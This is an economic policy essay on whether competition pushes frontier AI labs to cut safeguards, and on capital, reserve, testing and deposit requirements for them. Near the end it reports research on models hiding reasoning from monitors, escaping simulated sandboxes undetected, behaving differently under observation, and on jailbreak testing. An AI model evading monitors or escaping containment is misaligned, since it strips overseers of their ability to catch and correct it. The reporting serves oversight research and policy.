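A lab can reason this way without wanting to leave its victims uncompensated. Suppose three labs sell models that could each help criminals shut down a power grid, and together they create a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. If one lab withdrew its model, most of the criminals would use another, and the chance would fall only to 0.9%. The withdrawal would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, so a lab that cared about every victim might still keep selling its model if the model did more than $1 billion of good a year. But if all three labs reason this way, together they account for only $3 billion of the $10 billion of expected harm they create each year.

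Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' if it relies heavily on this argument to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high. In that case, both its board and the trust that elects most of the directors must also approve.

General optimism about AI does not explain the rewrite well. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Amodei may be more optimistic about his own company, since he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that developers who make the right choices can make the risks very small. The race for the prize fits the policy's text better, because the policy warns against falling behind.

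Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more forgiving, arguing that it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. But GovAI worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic credits its first policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, so a weaker policy could spread in the same way.

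### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had written an exception for competition into its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, ten months earlier, in April 2025. The framework bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a "Critical" model, it requires safeguards even during development.

OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

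The conditions do restrain OpenAI, and it would have to announce an adjustment, which would let outsiders see it. But the condition about overall risk is easier to satisfy than it looks, because once a dangerous model is on sale, a second one may add little to the total, as in the example of the three labs. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The three companies evidently expect some safeguards to be too expensive for one of them to adopt alone. None of these passages shows that a lab has lowered a safeguard to keep up with competitors.

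OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. The promises described here are therefore in the companies' voluntary policies, and the main penalty for breaking them is a loss of reputation.

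### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had automated much of its testing and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder notes that the framework OpenAI published that month provides for automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews.

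Faster tools could explain part of the reduction in testing time. Automated tools can repeat a known test thousands of times in an afternoon, but they are less likely to discover a danger nobody thought to test for. A lab would shorten its tests if it were in a hurry for sales, but also if its managers sincerely expected to find nothing. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many dangerous capabilities it discovered only after release.

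That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* records the criticism that followed. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a separate report. The reply is reasonable with respect to tail risk, because within days OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model, and published a report on it.

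Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety document. It said it had already tested the model and would publish the document when the model became generally available. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety documentation about six weeks later, although Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Both companies may have done the tests on time, but outsiders could not check the results while the public was already using the models.

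In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its "ASL-3" protections, a stricter set of safeguards that it was about to apply for the first time. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in its list of changes that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model added little to that danger. The explanation is coherent, but the timing raises the suspicion that the company would otherwise have had to delay the release.

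In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The dispute shows how much discretion a lab has when it both writes the rule and decides whether a model falls under it, but it is not evidence that OpenAI won any customers by reading the rule narrowly.

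### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's S-1 warns investors that delaying or restricting a model may hurt its competitive position. The company had a legal reason to mention this risk even if it thought the risk was remote. But Mowshowitz finds the same concern at the centre of Anthropic's business plan. The company intends to use its models to build better ones, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it plays down how much it would give up for safety.

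Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that public investors would add to the pressure. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe.

Investors reacted differently to the first test. On 30 November 2026, twelve days after Anthropic priced its shares, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and was moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The share price rose by about 7% when the market opened, which would be worth about $105 billion at the share sale's $1.5 trillion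 valuation.

Anthropic's growth puts a rough ceiling on the cost of the delay. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that growth came from new models, a six-week delay would leave revenue about 16% lower at any later date, which is almost $4 billion in a quarter with $24 billion of sales. The true cost is probably far smaller, because Anthropic is also winning new business with its existing models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

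The rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors may have bought shares because they believed Anthropic had made a breakthrough. The delay also benefits Anthropic itself, since a thief who stole the model would take part of the company's lead as well as endangering the public.

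Amodei's own proposals give a better idea of how far competition holds Anthropic back. He wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly measures the extra caution that its chief executive recommends for all labs but has not adopted alone. Since he considers the longer wait justified, optimism about the danger cannot explain the gap, but fear of losing either the race or ordinary sales could.

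Anthropic has also done safety work that few customers would notice. In October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the system is meant to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. This work mostly protects people who are not Anthropic's customers, so the incentive to win customers cannot fully explain it.

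### Moonshot and Mythos

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese lab Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

This is surprising from a company that faces little risk of having to pay victims damages. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and an American hospital would find it very hard to trace an attack to a downloaded copy and then collect damages from a Chinese company. Moonshot also cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, so removing dangerous material before training is one of the few safeguards it has.

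Moonshot probably gave up little. Most customers don't buy a model to attack computers, and Sebastian Raschka wrote in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid giving American politicians another reason to restrict Chinese models. Even so, the company protected outsiders and accepted a lower score on a published test in a market where such scores attract customers.

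Anthropic gave up more when it restricted its Mythos models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Mythos was a general-purpose model, and many of the excluded customers would have paid to use it for ordinary work.

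Anthropic could still earn money under the restriction, since it charged the chosen organisations for use beyond an initial $100 million of credits, and the announcement brought it enormous publicity. A lab that is short of computing power also loses less by turning customers away. A wave of attacks traced to Mythos could have cost Anthropic far more than a few months of extra sales would have earned. A company with valuable future profits to protect might have made the same choice for its owners' sake, as Keeley's banks did. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that labs always take the extra sales, but it doesn't show what they would do if nobody could trace the harm to them.

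### What customers pay for

Businesses that buy AI models ask about security, privacy and reliability, but these mostly protect the buyer. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed American companies in mid-2025 and found that performance influenced their choice of model more than price did. In the previous year, 11% had switched suppliers, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier.

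Anthropic led that survey with 32% of business use, compared with 25% for OpenAI. This is weak evidence that a reputation for caution attracts customers, because Menlo had invested in Anthropic and Claude's strength in writing software explains the lead at least as well. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown largely to the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's, which suggests that caution did not keep customers loyal to models they liked less.

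Safeguards can annoy customers, and labs advertise when they reduce the annoyance. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer safety interventions on medical and biological questions in its new models, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, and Anthropic was further along.

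A lab can reduce safety interventions without increasing danger. Suppose its old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, of which 10 were dangerous. A more accurate system could block 150, including all 10, and so cut interventions by 85% without increasing the risk to outsiders. A careless system could achieve the same reduction while letting most of the dangerous requests through. Customers would be equally pleased with either system because they experience only the interruptions. Their satisfaction therefore gives a lab a reason to reduce interventions, but no reason to check that it still blocks the dangerous requests.

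The best evidence that some customers care about outsiders comes from consumers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on 28 February as on the day before. Claude became the top free app in Apple's American App Store.

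Those customers were reacting to a public dispute about how a government would deliberately use AI, and a small chance of an accident years from now gives them no such event to react to. Business customers may have reacted in the opposite way. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

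Employees may push labs toward safety more than customers do. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. His account is self-interested and he offers no figures, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, they understand the dangers, and many of them care about people who will never buy the product. Anthropic can face this pressure too. Nolan reported in November that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

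### Why nobody has measured the gain

To measure how much market share a lab gains by taking tail risk, a researcher would need to separate the effect of a missing safeguard from everything else customers notice. Labs usually change their safeguards when they release a new model, which may also be faster, cheaper or more capable. They rarely publish what a safeguard costs, and nobody can observe the small change it makes to the chance of catastrophe. Research on banks was easier because Keeley could use changes in state branching laws, which individual banks did not choose, and regulators kept records of hundreds of failures.

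A researcher could start to test whether labs trade safety for market share by studying Anthropic's reduction in safety interventions. With the company's sales records, the researcher could compare customers in medicine and biology, who were promised 85% fewer interruptions, with customers whose work had rarely triggered the safeguards. If spending by the first group grew faster after the change, the difference would be a rough estimate of the revenue Anthropic had lost to the interruptions. To find out whether the company had also taken on more tail risk, the researcher would need to know how many dangerous requests the new safeguards let through that the old ones had stopped.

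## What would a capital requirement for an AI lab look like?

A bank's capital requirement would change very little if applied to a frontier AI lab, because the lab's owners already supply most of its money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and that the notes it owed investors have in effect become shares. One share sale in spring 2026 raised $65 billion, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

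Suppose a lab has $250 billion of assets and owes $50 billion. Its capital is $200 billion, or 80% of its assets, which is ten times the 8% that the first Basel accord required for an ordinary business loan. If the lab causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for no more than a quarter of it. A lab with $1 billion of assets and no debts would have a capital ratio of 100%, but could pay for no more than a thousandth of the same damage.

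The ratio could also leave out some of a lab's borrowing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

Bank rules on "operational risk" are closer to what a lab would need. They require banks to hold capital against losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, in addition to the capital they hold against bad loans. Basel II, the 2004 revision of the accord, gave banks the option of holding 15% of their average yearly gross income. Income roughly indicates how much business a bank does, and so how much could go wrong, though it doesn't measure the danger of fraud. The equivalent for a lab is a minimum asset requirement, which obliges a company to own, or post in advance, enough to pay for harm it might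 cause.

### Owning money or posting it

American coal mining shows why it matters whether a company posts money or only owns it. Since 1977, federal law has required mining companies to post a bond before they dig, so that the state can restore the land if the company fails. Some states let large companies promise the money instead, based on their financial accounts. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding.

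Posted money also puts victims ahead of other creditors. In the earlier blackout example, a lab with $249 billion in cash went bankrupt owing $125 billion to victims and $400 billion to suppliers, and the victims collected $59 billion. If an independent custodian had held $100 billion of that cash for victims alone, they would have collected about $109 billion. The suppliers would have received $50 billion less. That risk would give suppliers a reason to ask about the lab's safeguards before signing a contract.

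But the lab's owners could still lose the same $249 billion, whether the money is all in the lab's own account or partly held by a custodian. A requirement increases the owners' stake only if it makes them put in more money or stops them from taking money out. Any proposal therefore has separate effects on what victims receive and what owners can lose.

### Reserves tied to revenue

A former investment-bank trader has proposed that labs hold reserves equal to a share of their token revenue. (A token is a short piece of text, and labs usually charge business customers by the token.) The percentages are illustrative and rise as a model becomes more capable and harder to check.

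| Type of model | Evidence of safety | Reserve as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded or specialised | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General, audited | Passes standard tests and thorough outside attacks | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and opaque | Acts autonomously, and nobody can verify its reasoning | 20–35% or more |

Under the proposal, independent researchers would do the scoring, because a lab's own safety staff receive part of their pay in its shares. The proposal also relies on pressure from investors. If a lab's models grew more capable without becoming easier to check, its reserve would grow faster than its revenue, and its share price would fall.

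The leading models fit both of the last two rows. They pass standard tests and outside experts attack them before release, but they also act autonomously and reason in ways that nobody can fully verify. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales are about $67 billion. Its reserve could be $3.4 billion at the bottom of the middle band or $23.5 billion at 35%, depending on how an official read the two descriptions.

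Formal proof would not be enough on its own. A computer can check a proof that a program sorts a list correctly because mathematicians can define a sorted list exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of text that would help someone make a weapon. Even if proofs covered 80% of a model's outputs, the other 20% could cause the catastrophe. The proposal would therefore combine proofs with attacks by testers and checks on behaviour.

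Revenue is also a poor guide to the harm a model could do. A company that gives away a dangerous open-weight model earns no token revenue from it, so the 35% rule would require no capital against that model. The same is true of a model that escapes during testing, before it has earned anything. The rule would also favour the lab that underprices. If the careful lab in the two-lab example earns $40 billion and its rival sells the same number of tokens at a 5% discount, the careful lab must hold $14 billion and the rival only $13.3 billion. A rule based on the number of tokens sold, or on the computing power used to train and run a model, would not favour the lab that underprices in this way.

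### Testing and restrictions instead of money

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) keeps the structure of the bank rules, but instead of holding more capital, a lab with a riskier model would have to give it more testing, more time and tighter restrictions. The scheme covers only models that labs use for their own research and engineering. Labs usually run their most capable versions internally first, and few laws cover that use.

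Three scores determine the size of the buffer. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = C × A × R.

*C* is the computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *A* measures autonomy from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* measures reach on a similar scale, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

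The second score counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. Each hour counts for less if the tester depends on the lab or has limited access:

weighted hours = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ.

Here *h* is a tester's hours, *ι* the tester's independence and *α* the tester's access. The third score, robustness, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and restrains its use of tools when testers try to make it fail.

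Mehta applies the scores to a hypothetical research agent with about 400 users inside a lab. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It scores 0.70 for autonomy because it has many tools and persistent memory but can't release code by itself. It scores 0.15 for reach because it can write to a system that feeds the lab's production software. Multiplying training compute, autonomy and reach gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

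The lab has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, however, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the upper figures, which makes secrecy costly. They give 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier begins. (Full disclosure of the tools might not be enough to escape that tier. With autonomy fixed at 0.70 and reach still uncertain, the upper figure is 5.25 × 10²⁵.)

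The lab has also logged plenty of testing, but most of it counts for little.

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. The agent has 588 hours, and it scores 0.62 because its good behaviour weakens during long tasks. The lab must therefore cut most of the agent's outward connections, stop it from writing to the production system until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. All these thresholds are illustrative.

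These restrictions delay a lab, and time may be what it values most. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost a lab as much as the $2 billion safeguard, and nobody had to set money aside. Mehta would also tighten the requirements when capability rises quickly across the leading labs, just as bank regulators can raise capital requirements during a lending boom.

The formulas have some gaps. For example, the agent needs 412 more weighted hours, which the lab's own testers could supply by working another 1,373 hours, or one week's work for 35 people. Mehta partly guards against this by requiring an independent evaluation and suggesting a discount for testers who repeat each other's work.

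Measuring autonomy against the industry's leader also means that a system's score can fall even if the system hasn't changed. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the research agent's autonomy score would halve. Its upper figure would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier. A capital requirement meant to reflect possible harm needs a fixed scale, although the moving scale Mehta wants makes sense for deciding where inspectors should look first.

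Reach is the hardest factor to judge, because an accident can change it. A powerful model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, has almost no reach, so its score is close to zero. If it escapes, its reach could become the largest in the industry. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for highly capable models, and the scheme's safety depends heavily on that minimum.

Mehta acknowledges that AI differs from banking in three ways. Auditors have no records of a model's capability to check as they would a bank's books. No market constantly reprices a model's danger the way investors revalue a bank's debts. And no institution can reverse an AI accident, whereas a central bank can lend to a failing bank. Mehta also concedes that ratios and tiers could look rigorous without being so, and wants a trial before anyone relies on them. Because banks learned to game their risk weights, the scheme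 would also publish each lab's own score beside a standard one so that outsiders could see the difference.

### Money forfeited for an unsafe launch

Tan would require a lab to deposit money with an independent custodian before it deploys AGI. The custodian would hold the money until the deployment proved safe. A lab that launched without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan's reason for collecting the money in advance is that nobody would be left to collect a penalty after an existential disaster.

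Unlike the cost of a shared disaster, posted money affects the choice between leading and following, because only the leader can lose it. The leader's payoff falls, the follower's stays the same, and the smallest prize for which a lab would deploy first rises to

V* = [I + (1 − π)P] / [π(1 − 2S)].

*P* is the sum posted. As in the earlier example, the cost of deployment *I* is $50 billion, the chance *π* that the AI is safe is 90%, and the follower's share *S* is zero. With these values, each extra $100 billion posted raises the threshold by about $11 billion.

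This formula does not quite match the rule Tan describes. It multiplies the posted sum by the chance that the AI is unsafe, which assumes a lab loses the money only in that case. If a lab loses the money for every launch without a certificate, the whole sum counts, and the threshold changes substantially, to (I + P) / [π(1 − 2S)].

| Sum posted | Smallest prize worth racing for, if only an unsafe AI forfeits the money | Smallest prize worth racing for, if any uncertified launch forfeits it |
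|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $56 billion | $56 billion |
| $100 billion | $67 billion | $167 billion |
| $300 billion | $89 billion | $389 billion |
| $850 billion | $150 billion | $1 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $389 billion | $3.4 trillion |

Deployment is an expected loss for the two players combined until the prize reaches $389 billion. Under Tan's formula, deterring a lab from deploying for any smaller prize takes the $3 trillion penalty calculated earlier. Tan calls a sum of this kind impossible in practice when the disaster is global ruin. Under the rule as Tan describes it, forfeiture is certain, so $300 billion would be enough. The reduction is greater for a tail risk. If the AI had a 1% chance of being unsafe instead of 10%, certain forfeiture would need only a hundredth of the penalty the formula requires.

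The smaller sum gives narrower protection, because a lab with a certificate risks none of it. It gives the lab a strong reason to obtain the certificate, but the certifier must then decide whether the model is safe. In effect, this is a licence with a very large fine for ignoring it. A government would also have to forbid labs to launch before posting the money, because otherwise a lab could launch with nothing to forfeit.

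Tan suggests two ways to hold the money, an escrow account and a catastrophe bond. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, outside investors put up the money and lose it if the disaster happens. That helps pay victims but does little to deter the lab. To do that, the bond would have to put the lab's own money at risk.

### How large should the requirement be?

In the two-lab example, the $2 billion safeguard halves a 1% yearly risk, so it pays for itself only if the lab has $400 billion at stake, ten times its yearly revenue of $40 billion. At the trader's highest band, 20% to 35% of revenue, the lab would hold $8 billion to $14 billion in capital.

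Even that comparison overstates the reserve's effect. The lab already stood to lose $100 billion, and it could set aside $14 billion of that without its owners risking any more money. If the owners added $14 billion of new money, the safeguard would reduce their expected losses by $570 million a year instead of $500 million, and they still would not pay $2 billion for it.

A reserve of that size could still help pay victims of smaller accidents. Both the right sum and the yearly cost of keeping it idle depend on what the reserve is for.

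| Purpose | Sum | Years of revenue | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve at 35% of revenue | $14 billion | 0.35 | $0.14 billion | $0.84 billion |
| Pay for damage like Hurricane Katrina's | $125 billion | 3 | $1.25 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Make the safeguard worth buying | $400 billion | 10 | $4 billion | $24 billion |
| Pay for the whole catastrophe | $1 trillion | 25 | $10 billion | $60 billion |

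The 6% column assumes that the lab's investors expect a 10% return and that the reserve earns 4% in government bonds. That probably exaggerates the cost, since shareholders should accept a lower return from a safer company, as they should from a safer bank. The 1% column is a guess at the cost after that adjustment, which is mainly tax on the interest, the expense of raising the money, and good projects the lab can no longer afford.

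Even the smaller cost matters when the sums are this large. The safeguard makes society $3 billion a year better off. The owners would have to add $300 billion to raise their stake from $100 billion to $400 billion. If keeping that money idle cost society more than 1% a year, the requirement would cost more than the safeguard was worth. Tax doesn't count toward that cost, because the government receives it. Locking up ten years' revenue is an expensive way to obtain one safeguard, though a $400 billion stake might justify other precautions as well.

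Raising the money would be hard too. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that at the end of June 2026 only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic, but even after later share sales Anthropic was well short of $400 billion. It also needs its cash for the computing power it has agreed to buy. A regulator could accept a bank's guarantee or a wealthy parent's promise instead of cash. That would let the lab use more of its money in its business, but a guarantor would charge for the risk and might struggle to pay after a national disaster.

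The $400 billion figure is the safeguard's cost divided by the reduction in risk, so its accuracy depends on the estimate of that reduction. A tenfold disagreement about the reduction produces a tenfold disagreement about the requirement. If the safeguard reduced the yearly risk by a full percentage point, a stake of $200 billion would be enough. If it reduced the risk by a tenth of a point, the lab would need $2 trillion at stake. That is more than the catastrophe would cost, so a safeguard with so small an effect would not be worth buying.

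### Can anyone measure the risk?

Banks can estimate the risk of a mortgage from millions of earlier mortgages. Labs have caused no catastrophe on the scale considered here, but that is still weak evidence about their risk. If each lab had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, five labs would have to operate for about 60 years before the chance of a clean record fell below 5%, the usual statistical threshold, and regulators need to set risk weights long before then.

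Better records of small accidents would help insurers price small risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses, because insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. But EconoFact cautions that past harms will often be a weak guide to the most important future harms. For example, even many reports of chatbots giving wrong refund advice would not help insurers estimate the chance of AI causing an epidemic.

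The main alternative is to test the models, which can show whether a safeguard has become stronger. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long expert testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. Yet the testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined.

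A 40-fold increase in the time testers need to break a safeguard does not mean a 40-fold reduction in risk. It might stop nearly everyone who would give up after an hour but almost nobody willing to spend a month. To set a risk weight, a regulator would need to know how many people of each kind there are. The test ranks two safeguards but does not measure the difference between them in dollars.

Tests may also become less informative as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*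 that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

One of those properties is that a model writes down its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The researchers estimated that a strong competition student would need about 40 minutes for the hardest of these problems, compared with six minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve. Recent models were also better at keeping specified topics out of their written reasoning when told to.

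In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The result makes it harder to justify a low score for reach on the grounds that a model is in a sandbox, though it does not show that a released model would escape.

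The report also says that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. Unlike a bank loan, a model might behave better when it recognises a test, and the lab could then receive a lower capital requirement than it should. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

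A regulator could treat uncertainty as a reason for a higher requirement, as both Mehta and the former trader do. That would give labs a reason to make their models easier to check. But if every leading model becomes opaque, every leading lab will end up in the highest band, and the requirement will no longer distinguish careful labs from careless ones.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

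Insurers faced a similar lack of data on terrorism after September 11, 2001. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying an exercise that grew out of the federal terrorism insurance programme. Each year, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them.

The scenarios are very specific. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with the wind blowing from the south-west at five to ten miles an hour. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia at about the time a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to recover. Insurers add up the claims they would face on policies sold in the affected places, then work out how much they would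 pay themselves and how much the government would pay.

Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of them respond. An estimate from that year put their number above 700. By comparison, 57 firms took part in Lloyd's of London's 2023 disaster exercises. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. One case the insurers have modelled, an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion.

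For AI, the exercise would probably improve estimates of how much a catastrophe would cost. A blackout damages the same hospitals and factories whether a model or a storm causes it, and insurers already know what those buildings are worth. These estimates would help a regulator decide how much money to reserve for victims. They would be less complete for an epidemic or a cyberattack that spread around the world, because insurers count only insured losses and much of the harm would be uninsured.

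The terrorism exercise estimates the cost of an attack but not its likelihood. A requirement meant to change a lab's decisions needs both. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version in which one team invents catastrophes and insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. In its simplest form, expected yearly loss is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event.

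Suppose the underwriters estimated a 0.2% yearly chance of a two-week blackout costing $125 billion, and a 0.05% yearly chance of an engineered epidemic costing $1 trillion. The blackout adds $250 million to expected yearly losses and the epidemic adds $500 million. The total is too low because it leaves out any catastrophe that nobody imagined. *Dark Speculation* treats this omission as the central difficulty with AI, and proposes to reduce it by writing and pricing new catastrophe stories year after year. It also recommends keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, who can reject a vivid but implausible story by giving it a tiny probability.

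The stories would be most useful for setting risk weights if underwriters priced each one with and without a particular safeguard. The difference between the two prices would be an estimate of the safeguard's value, which is missing from the $400 billion calculation. The estimate would still be a judgement, but the underwriters would have no stake in the lab, and a regulator could see how widely they disagreed.

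Carpenter and his co-authors value underwriters partly because they risk money on such judgements. Insurers who sell terrorism cover lose money if they misjudge the risk, but many insurers now exclude AI from their policies, so a mistaken estimate of an AI catastrophe would cost them nothing. The exercise would be more reliable if the participants also sold some of the cover they were pricing. At a few million dollars a year, though, it would be worth running even if it only narrowed the range of costs.

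### A flat rule or risk weights?

A flat rule would avoid most of these measurements by requiring the same sum from every lab whose models passed some threshold of capability. Labs would have no score to game, and officials would not have to decide whether a lab's risk was 1% or 0.5%. But a careful lab would have to hold as much capital as a careless one. The rule would also burden small companies most. If holding capital idle cost 3% a year, a $50 billion requirement would cost $1.5 billion annually, which a leading lab could afford but a start-up could not.

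Risk weights can influence a lab with much less money, because they reward a safeguard directly. Suppose a regulator requires an extra $50 billion in capital from any lab without the safeguard in the two-lab example. If idle capital costs 3% a year, buying the safeguard saves the rival $1.5 billion a year on top of the $0.5 billion it already saves in expected damages, which together equal the safeguard's $2 billion price. A $50 billion difference between two requirements has the same effect as a $300 billion increase in the owners' stake. If the rival buys the safeguard, nobody has to keep the $50 billion idle.

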